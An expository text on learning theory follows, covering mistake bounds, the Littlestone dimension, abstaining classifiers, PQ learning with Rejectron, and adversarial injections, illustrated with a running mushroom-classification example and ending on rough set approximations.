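In online learning, the learner predicts one object's decision in each round and then sees the correct decision. This setting makes no assumption about where objects come from, so it also covers cases like the customers from a new branch. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) lets an adversary choose both the objects and their order.

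Under these conditions, a low past error rate does not mean that the next prediction is likely to be right. An adversary can present o1 a thousand times, which brings the learner's error rate close to zero, and then switch to mushrooms with new odours. A limit on the total number of mistakes holds for any sequence, but it does not determine when the mistakes happen. If a learner can make at most two mistakes and has made one in its first thousand predictions, it may still be wrong about the next mushroom. Blum (2025) points out in the lecture slides *Online learning* that asking how many examples a learner needs no longer makes sense, because the same examples may keep coming back. The learner gains no information from these repeats, but they do not add to its mistakes if it predicts them correctly.

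### The Halving Algorithm

Suppose the learner has N candidate rules, one of which is always right, though the learner doesn't know which. The *Halving Algorithm* keeps a list of the rules that have been right so far and repeats three steps:

1. When an object arrives, work out what every rule on the list predicts.
2. Predict the more common answer, choosing either one in a tie.
3. After finding out the correct decision, cross out every rule that got it wrong.

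Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the rules on the list made it too, and step 3 removes them. After m mistakes, at most N/2^m rules remain. The rule that is always right stays on the list, so N/2^m is at least 1 and m is at most log₂ N. With a million candidates, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, however long the sequence. The bound also holds for more than two decisions, such as toxicity scores from 0 to 10, if the algorithm predicts the most common score. After a mistake, only the rules that gave the correct score remain. They cannot outnumber the rules that gave the most common score, so they make up at most half of the list.

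All five of the following rules fit o1 to o4.

| Rule | Poisonous if | n1 | n2 | n3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the odour is foul | edible | edible | edible |
| B | there is any odour | edible | edible | poisonous |
| C | the odour is foul, or the cap or odour is not in the training table | edible | poisonous | poisonous |
| D | the cap is red, or is brown and the habitat is meadow | poisonous | edible | edible |
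| E | the cap is neither white nor brown, or is brown and the habitat is meadow | poisonous | poisonous | edible |

Since log₂ 5 is about 2.3, the learner makes at most two mistakes. Suppose D is always right and the learner predicts "poisonous" in a tie. When n1 arrives, A, B and C outvote D and E, so the learner predicts "edible". This is its first mistake, and the learner crosses out A, B and C. D and E then tie on n2, so the learner predicts "poisonous" and is wrong again. Only D is left, and the learner is right about n3 and every later mushroom. If B had been the correct rule, the learner would have made no mistakes.

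On the 24 descriptions that the recorded values allow, A, B and C agree with one another, and so do D and E. This leaves only two distinct candidates, so the algorithm would make at most one mistake. The second mistake above arose because D and E extend the same pattern to green caps differently. If the learner's candidates are all 2²⁰ labellings that fit the table, the bound is 20 mistakes on 20 unseen descriptions, which allows every prediction to be wrong.

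In a variant that Blum describes, a learner with reasons to favour some rules gives them larger shares of the vote in advance. It makes at most log₂(1/p) mistakes if the correct rule's share is p. For example, if B gets half of the vote and is correct, the learner makes at most one mistake. A learner that prefers rules with short descriptions, much as Ebtekar and colleagues propose, makes at most one mistake per bit of the correct rule's description.

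### When no rule is always right

If every rule is sometimes wrong, the Halving Algorithm can eliminate all of them, leaving none to predict with. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes a learner that reduces a rule's influence instead of removing the rule. Each rule starts with a weight of 1. The learner adds up the weights of the rules that predict each decision and chooses the decision with the larger total. After a mistake, it multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by a fixed factor, such as one half.

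With halved weights, the proof takes a few lines. At each mistake, at least half of the total weight belongs to rules that were wrong. Halving those weights removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes the total is at most N(3/4)^M. If the best rule has made m mistakes, its own weight is at least (1/2)^m, and this cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ (m + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (m + log₂ N).

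The bound is good when the best rule is nearly perfect. But if the best of five rules is wrong about 200 of 1,000 mushrooms, the learner may make up to 487 mistakes, barely fewer than the 500 expected from tossing a coin. A milder penalty lowers the factor on m towards 2, but not below it.

The learner does better if it picks one rule at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows it. Blum shows that if the adversary fixes the correct decision before the random pick, a suitably tuned penalty keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most m + 2√(m ln N). In the example, this bound is 236.

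The *regret* of a learner is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number made by the best single candidate, chosen in hindsight. Here the expected regret is at most 36. Over T rounds it is at most 2√(T ln N), so the regret per round approaches zero as T grows. Mistakes may still be common, because if every candidate misclassifies half of the mushrooms with new odours, a learner with no regret may misclassify half of them too.

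### Thresholds and the Littlestone dimension

The bounds so far grow with the number of candidates, so they are useless for an infinite family. Under the i.i.d. assumption, an infinite family can still be easy to learn. The rules "poisonous if the cap is at least t centimetres wide" have VC dimension 1, so by the VC bound, a threshold that correctly classifies 10,000 random mushrooms has an error of at most 11%, with 95% confidence.

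An adversary can make the same family impossible to learn. Suppose caps are up to 16 cm wide, and the first one measures 8 cm. If the learner predicts "edible", the adversary declares the mushroom poisonous and next presents a 4 cm cap. If the learner predicts "poisonous", the adversary declares it edible and next presents a 12 cm cap. Each new cap falls midway between the widest edible one and the narrowest poisonous one so far, so some threshold always fits all the answers and the problem stays realizable. Yet the learner is wrong every time, and with exact widths this can go on forever. Randomly picked caps cause far fewer mistakes because they seldom land in the gap once it is narrow.

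Littlestone found the quantity, now called the *Littlestone dimension*, that determines how many mistakes an adversary can force. Its definition uses a *mistake tree*, a plan for the adversary in which each branching point holds an object and has two branches, one for each decision. A family of rules shatters a tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the family gives all the decisions along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the family shatters, or infinity if it shatters complete trees of every depth.

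An adversary with a shattered tree of depth L starts at the top and always takes the branch that contradicts the learner's prediction. This forces any deterministic learner to make L mistakes, while some rule in the family agrees with every answer. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most L mistakes. It splits the remaining rules by their prediction for the new object and uses the prediction of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as all the remaining rules together, because joining their trees below the new object would give a deeper tree. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining rules.

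The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension. Shattering a set means labelling the same fixed objects in every way, but in a tree the next object can depend on the earlier answers, which lets the adversary narrow the range containing a threshold. If the rules can give every odour any label, both dimensions equal the number of possible odours, so each new odour can cause one more mistake. Restricting the rules can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. For example, if exactly one odour is poisonous, the Littlestone dimension is 1, however many odours there are.

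For numerical features, the dimension depends on the precision of the measurements. If the picker records cap widths in whole millimetres up to 160, there are 161 different threshold rules, and the best learner makes at most 7 mistakes, which is log₂ 161 rounded down. Recording tenths of a millimetre raises this to 10. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, found the exact maximum for rules of the form "poisonous if the width lies between s and t", and checked their formulas by computer. With 160 possible widths, the best learner makes at most 13 mistakes, and roughly doubling the number of widths adds two, one for each end of the interval. The obvious method, which waits for the first poisonous mushroom and then searches for each end by repeated halving, is not always optimal. With seven possible widths, an adversary can force it to make five mistakes,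 while the best learner makes at most four.

The Littlestone dimension L also limits how well a learner can do when no rule is perfect. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) reports that no learner, even a randomized one, can guarantee an expected regret below √(LT/8) over T rounds. For the 161 thresholds and 1,000 mushrooms, this is about 30 more mistakes than the best threshold makes.

A mistake bound can also be converted into a guarantee for random objects. Blum's conversion runs a learner that changes its rule only after a mistake until one rule has been right many times in a row. If the learner makes at most two mistakes, 74 correct predictions in a row on random mushrooms suffice for 95% confidence that the rule's error is at most 5%. A guarantee for random objects cannot, in general, be converted into a mistake bound. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*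 (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with thresholds on exact numbers, which have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

### Rules that are silent on an unseen value

Littlestone's proofs assume that every candidate gives a decision for every possible object, but rules read off a table often don't. For example, the rule "foul means poisonous and no odour means edible" covers the recorded odours but gives no prediction for n3, which smells of almond. If the learner treats a missing prediction as "edible" and n3 is poisonous, the Halving Algorithm eliminates the rule, even though it may be right about every foul-smelling and odourless mushroom.

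In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues allow rules to abstain. They call such a rule a *specialist*, which is awake when it predicts and asleep when it abstains. The learner combines the awake specialists' predictions and adjusts only their weights. When n3 arrives, the odour rule is asleep, while a rule based on cap and habitat is awake and predicts "edible", since o1 is also a brown mushroom from a wood. If n3 is poisonous, the cap-and-habitat rule loses weight relative to other awake rules that were right, and the odour rule keeps its weight for the next foul-smelling mushroom.

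The guarantee is weaker when any new object may arrive. There may be no rule that makes a prediction in every round, so Freund and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed mixture of specialists instead of the best single rule. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) still compares the learner with single rules, but counts regret only in the rounds when the rule makes a prediction. A learner can therefore be wrong about every almond-scented mushroom and have no regret relative to the odour rule, because that rule made no predictions about them.

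Earlier work by Blum, which Freund and colleagues discuss, assumed that at least one infallible specialist is awake in every round. This assumption fails for n4 if the rules cover only recorded values. None of n4's four values has been recorded, so every such rule is asleep, and the learner needs a default that the theory does not supply.

The learner can also add rules later. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) notes that the guarantees still hold if the learner treats a new rule as asleep in every round before it was added. Once a tester has found n3 poisonous, the learner can add "almond means poisonous", which helps with later almond-scented mushrooms but not with the first one. Another possible remedy is to let the learner itself decline to answer, but Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Perturbations* that even then it cannot learn intervals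 on a line from arbitrary sequences.

### When the correct decision stays hidden

The bounds also require someone to reveal the correct decision after every prediction, as the expert does in Polkowski's procedure. A picker without an expert might find out only by eating the mushroom. A picker who predicts "poisonous" and throws the mushroom away never learns whether the prediction was wrong. Learning theorists call this setting *apple tasting*. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a spam filter, whose users often never check the messages it blocks.

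Suppose that exactly one of an unlimited number of kinds of mushroom is edible. With full feedback, a picker who predicts "poisonous" until the edible kind turns up makes only one mistake. If only eating reveals the answer, the picker must either eat many poisonous kinds or risk throwing away the edible kind again and again. Raman and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes then grows in proportion to √T over T rounds. If instead exactly one kind is poisonous, the picker can eat everything until the first poisonous mushroom and again makes only one mistake. The Littlestone dimension is 1 in both cases, so it does not by itself determine the number of mistakes when only eating reveals the answer.

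If a finite list of N rules contains one that is always right, the picker can still make at most N − 1 mistakes by eating a mushroom whenever at least one remaining rule predicts "edible". If the mushroom is poisonous, at least one rule is removed from the list, but never the right one. The picker throws a mushroom away only when all the remaining rules predict "poisonous", so this is never a mistake. For the five mushroom rules, the limit is four mistakes instead of two, and every mistake would be eating a poisonous mushroom.

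*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the order of the objects. If the VC dimension is finite and some rule in the family is always right, the number of mistakes on n objects grows no faster than about √n, even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. With the cap-width thresholds, the picker can eat the mushrooms from narrowest to widest, stop at the first poisonous one and throw away the rest, making a single mistake. This works only if the picker has all the mushrooms before making the first prediction.

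## Guarantees for a classifier that may decline to answer

A *selective classifier* applies a rule to the objects in a certain set and abstains on all others. Chow began the study of such classifiers in 1957 with work on character recognition. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) starts from Chow's model, in which a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a fixed loss α. If mushrooms with a given description are poisonous with probability p, the better of the two decisions is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), and abstaining has a lower expected loss exactly when this probability exceeds α. When α is 0.1, the classifier answers only if its decision is at least 90% likely to be right, and when α is 0.5 or more, it has no reason to abstain.

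Chow's rule requires the probability p, which the table does not provide for n3 because its almond odour is new. If nothing links "almond" to the recorded odours, then for every rule that fits the table and classifies n3 as edible, another rule also fits and differs only in classifying almond-scented mushrooms as poisonous. Either decision is wrong under one of these two rules, and an adversary can present any number of almond-scented mushrooms, so the learner can rule out errors only by abstaining.

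### Abstaining wherever the rules disagree

The same reasoning gives a general strategy of answering only when all the rules in the family that fit the data agree. If the correct rule is in the family, a learner using this strategy never makes a mistake. It may abstain often, however. Rules A to E from the previous section all fit the four recorded mushrooms but disagree about n1, n2 and n3, so the learner abstains on all three. If the family allows any label for every description, the learner abstains on exactly the descriptions missing from the table, so its abstention rate on random objects equals the missing mass.

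A learner can do much better with a smaller family of rules. Suppose random mushrooms arrive one at a time, and each rule calls a mushroom poisonous if its cap is wider than some threshold. The learner abstains only on widths between the widest edible cap and the narrowest poisonous cap seen so far. Among the first i mushrooms, only the widest edible one and the narrowest poisonous one could have caused an abstention if they had come last. Since every order is equally likely, the learner abstains on the ith mushroom with probability at most 2/i. Over 1,000 mushrooms, this adds up to at most about 15 expected abstentions, and the learner makes no mistakes.

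The strategy is useless for intervals. If all recorded mushrooms are edible, a very narrow poisonous interval around any new width fits the record, and so does the rule that nothing is poisonous. The learner therefore abstains on every new width, even when the new mushrooms come from the same forest. Goel and colleagues explain the difference by the *star number* of a family, the largest s for which there are s objects, one central rule and s other rules, each differing from the central rule on exactly one of the objects. Thresholds have a star number of 2, while intervals have an infinite one because the central rule can be "nothing is poisonous" and the other rules can be narrow intervals around any number of widths. Only a finite star number guarantees that, for every distribution, the share of random objects on which the learner abstains tends to zero.

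The *knows-what-it-knows* framework, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, requires the same certainty for any sequence of objects. The learner must be right whenever it answers, and every "I don't know" counts against it. If one of N candidate rules is always right, the learner can abstain whenever the remaining rules disagree. The correct decision then eliminates at least one rule, so the learner abstains at most N − 1 times. For a million rules, the limit is 999,999 abstentions, compared with 19 mistakes for the Halving Algorithm. In 2010, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum allowed the learner some mistakes in return for fewer abstentions. Neither version can provide a guarantee for intervals.

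### Training in one forest, predicting in another

Goldwasser and colleagues make intervals learnable by separating training from testing. The learner receives n labelled objects from a distribution P and n unlabelled objects from an arbitrary distribution Q. The same correct rule, from a family of VC dimension d, determines the decisions in both. (d and n replace the v and N of the VC bound, as is usual in this literature.) The setting therefore allows any covariate shift but no concept shift.

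A learner *PQ-learns* the family if, for all P, Q and correct rules in the family, it satisfies

(share of P on which it abstains) + (share of Q that it gets wrong) ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough objects. The number needed may grow only polynomially with 1/ε and 1/δ. An abstention on an object from Q does not count as getting it wrong.

It may seem odd to limit abstentions on P when the learner will work on Q. But no learner can promise both few errors and few abstentions on Q. If every mushroom in the second forest smells of almond, and nothing links almond to the known odours, a learner that answers often may be wrong just as often. Limiting abstentions on P excludes the trivial learner that never answers, and it also limits abstentions on Q indirectly:

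abstentions on Q ≤ abstentions on P + TV(P, Q).

Here TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of objects. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no objects in common. The inequality holds because one can draw from Q by drawing from P and then replacing the object with probability TV(P, Q). Suppose nine tenths of the mushrooms in the second forest follow the distribution of the first, and the rest smell of almond, which never occurs in the first. The distance is then 0.1, so a learner that abstains on 1% of P abstains on at most 11% of Q.

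The learner has to see the unlabelled test objects before it decides where to abstain. Otherwise an adversary who finds a single object that the classifier labels incorrectly can fill the test set with copies of it, however rare such objects are under P.

Intervals show how the unlabelled objects help. Suppose that the poisonous mushrooms are those whose widths lie in some unknown interval, and that training mushrooms 5 and 6 cm wide were poisonous, while those 3 and 9 cm wide were edible. Widths from 5 to 6 must then be poisonous, and widths up to 3 or from 9 upwards must be edible. The learner avoids all errors by abstaining between 3 and 5 and between 6 and 9.

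If all the training mushrooms are edible, the poisonous interval must lie in a single gap between neighbouring training widths, or beyond the outermost ones. The learner counts the unlabelled mushrooms in each gap, abstains in every gap that contains more than k of them, and predicts "edible" elsewhere. It can make errors only in the gap that contains the interval, so it makes at most k errors.

With 10,000 training mushrooms, 10,000 test mushrooms and k = 100, the learner is wrong about at most 1% of the test set. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 100 test mushrooms each. If those gaps are average in size, they contain about 1% of P, and even the 100 widest gaps would typically contain about 6%. A larger k permits more errors but causes fewer abstentions. Setting k near √n keeps both rates near 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor.

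### The Rejectron algorithm

*Rejectron*, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this idea to any family of finite VC dimension:

1. Choose a rule h in the family that fits all the training objects.
2. Among the rules that also fit all the training objects, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test objects not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, abstain wherever this rule and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h for everything that remains.

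Suppose the family consists of rules A to E, h is A, and ε is 10%. Of 100 test mushrooms, 67 match recorded rows, 8 are like n1, 5 are like n2 and 20 are like n3. Rule A disagrees with B on 20 of them, with C on 25, with D on 8 and with E on 13. The algorithm picks C and abstains on the 25 mushrooms like n2 and n3. On the remaining 75, no rule disagrees with A except on the 8 mushrooms like n1, so the algorithm stops and calls those 8 edible. If D or E is correct, the algorithm is wrong about all 8, which is within the permitted 10%.

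The limit on errors holds because the correct rule is a candidate in step 2. If h were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the remaining test objects, the algorithm could have picked the correct rule and continued. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test set, so the algorithm runs for fewer than 1/ε rounds.

The algorithm rarely abstains on objects from P because every rule it uses fits the training data, so it never abstains on a training object. Fewer than 1/ε rules define the region where it abstains, which limits the shapes that region can take. If such a region held a large share of P, at least one of the n training objects would probably have fallen into it. This limits abstentions to order d/(εn), ignoring logarithms. Lowering ε reduces errors but increases abstentions, and the limits on the two are equal when ε is about √(d/n).

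Precisely, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on Q is at most 2ε* and the abstention rate on P at most ε*, where

ε* = √[ 8d ln(2n) / n ] + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For intervals, which have VC dimension 2, and 10,000 objects of each kind, this guarantee allows errors on up to 26% of Q and abstentions on up to 13% of P, at 95% confidence. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version for the given test objects, any number of which may be replaced by an adversary who knows h. In the same example, errors make up at most 7.6% of the test set, and so do abstentions on unreplaced objects.

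When P and Q are the same and the problem is realizable, a rule that fits the training data has an error of order d/n without abstaining. Halving a bound of that order takes about twice as many objects, compared with about four times as many for a bound of order √(d/n).

No algorithm can remove this difference in general. For every d, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a family and a pair of distributions for which any learner's expected abstention rate on P plus its expected error rate on Q is at least a constant times √(d/n) under some correct rule. This holds even with unlimited unlabelled objects. The guarantees are weaker still when no rule in the family is perfect. If the best rule is wrong about a share η of both forests, no learner can guarantee that both rates stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is 1%.

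### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on images from the EMNIST dataset of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images each, half of them new images of the same letters. To fill the rest of one set, they imitated a spammer by taking the first image of each letter that the classifier misread and making 3,000 copies, each with a barely visible change to one pixel. The rest of the other set was capital letters.

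The simplified version trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and abstains on images that clearly belong to the test set. With a suitable cut-off, it rarely abstained on ordinary letters and made few errors on the test sets. The researchers compared it with SelectiveNet, a neural network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain. On the set with capitals, SelectiveNet abstained on 45.89% of the images and had an error rate of 0.81%. On the set with spam, it abstained on 24.04%, little more than its 21.08% on ordinary letters, and its reported error rate was 76.78%. These test sets are easy for a method based on differences between training and test images, since half of one set consisted of near-copies of eight images.

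Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, list three practical obstacles to using the full algorithm. It handles only two decisions, and it has no safeguard against overfitting. Its search in step 2 also copies each of the n training objects more than n times to penalize disagreement there heavily, which produces about n² rows, or 100 million for 10,000 objects. Ginsberg and colleagues replace the copies with weights and use the method to raise an alarm about a whole test set. They train classifiers to agree with an existing model on its training data and disagree with it on the new objects. If the classifiers disagree with the model more on the new objects than on fresh objects from the training distribution, the shift is likely to harm the model. The test outperformed earlier ones, particularly with as few as ten new objects.

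### The price of abstaining

PQ learning gives an abstention on P the same weight as an error on Q, however harmful each is in practice. Kalai and Kanade instead assign Chow's loss α to each abstention on a test object. Their method chooses the abstentions that minimize the worst-case total loss over all rules that fit the training data. This calculation uses only the training data, the test objects and the family of rules, all of which the learner has.

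In the example with 100 test mushrooms, the remaining rules disagree about 33. If each abstention counts as 0.1 of an error, the method abstains on all 33, which is equivalent to 3.3 errors. Rejectron abstained on 25 and could have made up to 8 errors, for a worst-case total of 10.5.

Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected cost per test object is at most

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

The first term is the penalty a learner would incur if it knew which part of Q exceeds P and abstained only there. With intervals, 10,000 objects of each kind, an abstention penalty of 0.1 and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 0.010 + 0.006, or 1.6% of the loss from being wrong every time. When P and Q are the same, only the second term remains, so the rate is again of order d/n. This does not contradict the lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the method has no separate guarantee for abstentions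 on P. The method also works for linear regression, where the decision is a number, such as a toxicity score, and the loss is the squared error.

These methods require finding the best-fitting rule in a family, which can take impractically long even for *halfspaces*, rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. A faster approach, *testable learning with distribution shift*, first checks whether the test set resembles the training distribution and abstains on the entire set if it detects a difference. The earlier checks were so sensitive that a few unusual mushrooms could make the learner abstain on a whole basket.

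*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept a total variation distance of the same order as the target error ε. It also gives the first PQ learners for halfspaces and decision trees whose running time, for a fixed ε, does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

Their algorithms remove outliers before learning. They look for a polynomial in the features whose average square is much larger on the test set than under the training distribution. Nearly all the test objects with the most extreme values of this polynomial are then outliers, so the algorithms can remove them while losing few ordinary objects, and then search again. To be fast, the method needs a well-behaved training distribution, such as numerical features with a standard Gaussian distribution or two-valued features that behave like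 independent fair coins. The condition on two-valued features would usually fail in a real table of mushrooms, where odour may depend on habitat.

### Inserted objects in a random stream

When objects arrive one at a time, the learner cannot inspect a test set in advance. In their 2023 paper, Goel and colleagues consider a stream of random objects into which an adversary may insert others. Each round has four steps:

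1. The adversary decides whether to insert an object of its choice or to let through a random draw, which it has not seen.
2. The learner sees the object and either predicts its decision or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct decision, which always follows one fixed rule in the family.
4. The learner's score rises by one if it made a wrong prediction, or if it abstained on a random object.

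Abstentions on objects inserted by the adversary do not count against the learner, though the learner is never told which objects these were. If these abstentions counted, the adversary could increase the total indefinitely by inserting more doubtful objects.

The exemption makes intervals learnable. If a new width lies between two recorded neighbours with the same decision, the learner copies that decision, and otherwise it abstains. It can err only by calling a mushroom edible when its width lies in a poisonous interval that contains no earlier width. After that, the adversary can insert widths ever closer to the interval's two ends, but the learner abstains on them without penalty. On random mushrooms, the expected number of abstentions grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T.

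For other families, Goel and colleagues first assume that the learner knows the distribution of the random objects. It can calculate the probability that the remaining rules shatter k fresh draws, which measures how much is still undecided. When an object arrives, the learner recalculates this probability twice, first assuming that the object is poisonous and then that it is edible. If both results are at least 60% of the current value, which seldom happens with random objects, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the decision with the higher result, so a mistake reduces the measure by at least 40%. The learner starts with k = d and reduces k as the probabilities become negligible. In expectation, it makes at most d² ln T mistakes and 6d abstentions on random objects, however many objects the adversary inserts.

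Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve on this by combining all values of k in a single measure,

ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d,

where ρ_k is the probability that the remaining rules shatter k random draws and β is a number that the learner chooses. The learner abstains if both suppositions leave more than three quarters of the measure. The measure starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, loses at least a quarter with every mistake, and never falls below 1, because the correct rule always remains and ρ₀ is therefore 1. The number of mistakes is thus at most

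d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3),

and the expected number of abstentions on random objects is at most 2T/β. Setting β = T gives a number of mistakes of order d log T and at most two expected abstentions. With a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 rounds, the limits are 320 mistakes and 2 abstentions, compared with 921 and 60 in the 2023 paper.

### When the distribution is unknown

A learner who does not know the distribution cannot calculate these probabilities, and estimates from past objects are unreliable because the adversary may have inserted many of them. For this case, Goel and colleagues gave algorithms for families of VC dimension 1 and for boxes, rules that require each numerical feature to lie in an interval.

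The first version of the algorithm for VC dimension 1 contained an error. For each possible decision about a new object, it counted the recorded objects whose decisions would remain open under a leave-one-out test. If the larger count was high enough, it predicted the corresponding decision. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, showed that this fails for thresholds. After recording enough edible mushrooms, the algorithm predicts that every cap in the undecided gap is poisonous. When such a cap turns out to be edible, the count does not fall as the proof required, so the proof does not limit the number of mistakes.

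In the corrected algorithm, whenever the learner answers in the undecided region, it uses the decision of a reference rule fixed in advance, such as "nothing is poisonous". Heinzler also repaired the proof that few random objects can trigger an abstention. Over T rounds, the mistakes and the expected abstentions are then each at most √(T ln T), or about 303 when T is 10,000. For boxes with p features, Heinzler's more detailed proof gives a bound of p√(T ln T) mistakes, whereas the theorem of Goel and colleagues gives √(pT ln T). The thesis also extends the threshold learner to labels with random errors.

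Blanchard and colleagues settle the trade-off for every finite VC dimension, provided that the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. For any a from 0 up to but not including 1, a learner can achieve

mistakes of order T^a and expected abstentions of order dT^(1−a).

The balanced choice gives a total of order √(dT). With d = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constant factors, the learner can make about 100 mistakes and abstain 100 times, or make about 10 mistakes and abstain 1,000 times. The best earlier result for general families, by Yu and Blanchard, was of order T^(3/4), which is about 1,000 of each.

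These rates are the best possible up to constant factors. In the proof of the lower bound, the stream passes through many forests. Each forest has its own new kinds of mushroom, exactly one of which is poisonous. One forest, chosen at random, supplies the random objects, and the adversary inserts all the other objects. Since nothing distinguishes that forest from the rest, a learner can avoid mistakes only by abstaining in every forest, including the one where abstentions count.

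The upper bound holds even without independent draws, provided the ordinary objects are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The adversary may therefore choose even the ordinary objects, as long as their order is random. Nearly the same rates hold if the learner sees the correct decision only when it makes a prediction, as when a picker discards every doubtful mushroom untested. If the adversary can adapt its insertions to earlier draws, the dependence on T stays the same up to logarithmic factors, but the proof covers only families that satisfy a further condition, including halfspaces.

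### Changed rules, missing test sets and costly refusals

All these guarantees assume that the correct rule stays the same, so they do not protect against concept shift. If the correct rule changes, the rules that fit the old table may all give the same outdated decision, and the learner then does not abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues mention image filters, where the correct decision changes if the law changes.

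Most of the guarantees also require the learner's family of rules to contain the correct one. Rules A, D and E all classify n3 as edible, so a learner whose family contained only these three would do the same, even though none of its training examples smelled of almonds. Abstention protects only against possibilities that the family includes, so it can prevent a wrong answer on n3 only if the family also contains a rule that disagrees, such as B.

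PQ learning also needs a large collection of unlabelled test objects, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the numbers of training and test objects must both be of order d/ε² in the worst case. A picker who has only n3 lacks such a collection. A website that must classify images immediately can still run the method every night and review the refused images afterwards. Unlabelled objects may be available where labels are not, for example when privacy rules forbid anyone from reading and labelling messages. The sequential methods need no test set, but someone must reveal correct decisions as the stream continues.

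Whether a refusal is acceptable depends on what happens next. Throwing away a doubtful mushroom is a small loss, and a doctor can order another test. Refusals may also affect some people more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning to classify faces when the training data contains mostly light-skinned people, because the classifier might refuse dark-skinned people far more often. They recommend collecting more varied training data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

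When decisions form a sequence, as in driving, stopping can itself be dangerous. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to programs that imitate an expert's actions. The program learns from full recordings in one environment and from recordings without the expert's actions in another. It stops as soon as one of a small set of rival policies, all consistent with the full recordings, would act differently. The guarantee limits how often the program stops in the first environment and how much worse than the expert it does in the second before it stops. It does not cover harm caused by stopping, such as when a car stands still in traffic.

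## Extending rough set rules to new objects

Rejectron and similar methods compare many rules that fit the table. Rough set programs usually extract a short list of rules from the table and apply that list to every new object. To choose the rules, they start from the lower and upper approximations of a *concept*, two sets that Pawlak defined for recorded objects. A concept is any set of objects, such as the poisonous mushrooms.

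### Certainty within the table

For a chosen set of features, let [x] be the set of recorded objects that are indiscernible from x. The approximations of a concept X are

lower approximation = all recorded x for which [x] lies entirely inside X,

upper approximation = all recorded x for which [x] contains at least one member of X.

In the terms of Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rough sets: Some extensions*, objects in the lower approximation belong to X "with certainty", and objects in the upper approximation possibly belong to it. Objects in the upper but not the lower approximation form the *boundary region*. If the boundary region is empty, X is *crisp*, and otherwise it is *rough*. For the concept "poisonous", which contains o2 and o3, the result depends on the features:

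| Features | Indiscernible groups | Lower approximation | Upper approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | each object alone | o2, o3 | o2, o3 |
| odour | {o1, o4}, {o2, o3} | o2, o3 | o2, o3 |
| cap | {o1, o3}, {o2}, {o4} | o2 | o1, o2, o3 |
| habitat | {o1, o2}, {o3, o4} | none | all four |

"With certainty" means only that the table contains no exception. Judging by cap color alone, o2 is certainly poisonous because it is the only red mushroom in the table. If a tester adds a harmless red mushroom, o2 moves to the boundary region, even though o2 itself has not changed.

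A crisp concept is not evidence that the features predict the decision. In a table without repeated rows, such as Abalone, every object is indiscernible only from itself, so every concept is crisp. Shuffling the decisions at random would not change this.

### The empty neighbourhood

Pawlak and Skowron also give a more general version, which replaces "lies entirely inside" with a degree. Each object x has a neighbourhood I(x), which in the standard case is [x]. The standard measure of how far a set Y is included in a set X is

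ν(Y, X) = |Y ∩ X| / |Y| if Y is not empty, and 1 if Y is empty.

An object is in the lower approximation of a set if its neighbourhood is included in the set to degree 1, and in the upper approximation if the degree is above 0. Judged by cap colour, o1 has the neighbourhood {o1, o3}, which is included in "poisonous" to degree 1/2.

The convention for empty sets never matters for a recorded object, because its neighbourhood contains at least the object itself. But n4's values match no row, so its neighbourhood in the table is empty. The formula then gives a degree of inclusion of 1 for both "poisonous" and "edible", and n4 belongs with certainty to both. If we use all four features, the same happens to n1, n2 and n3. The original definitions fail differently. The empty set is a subset of every concept but shares no member with any, so n4 would be certainly poisonous without being possibly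 poisonous.

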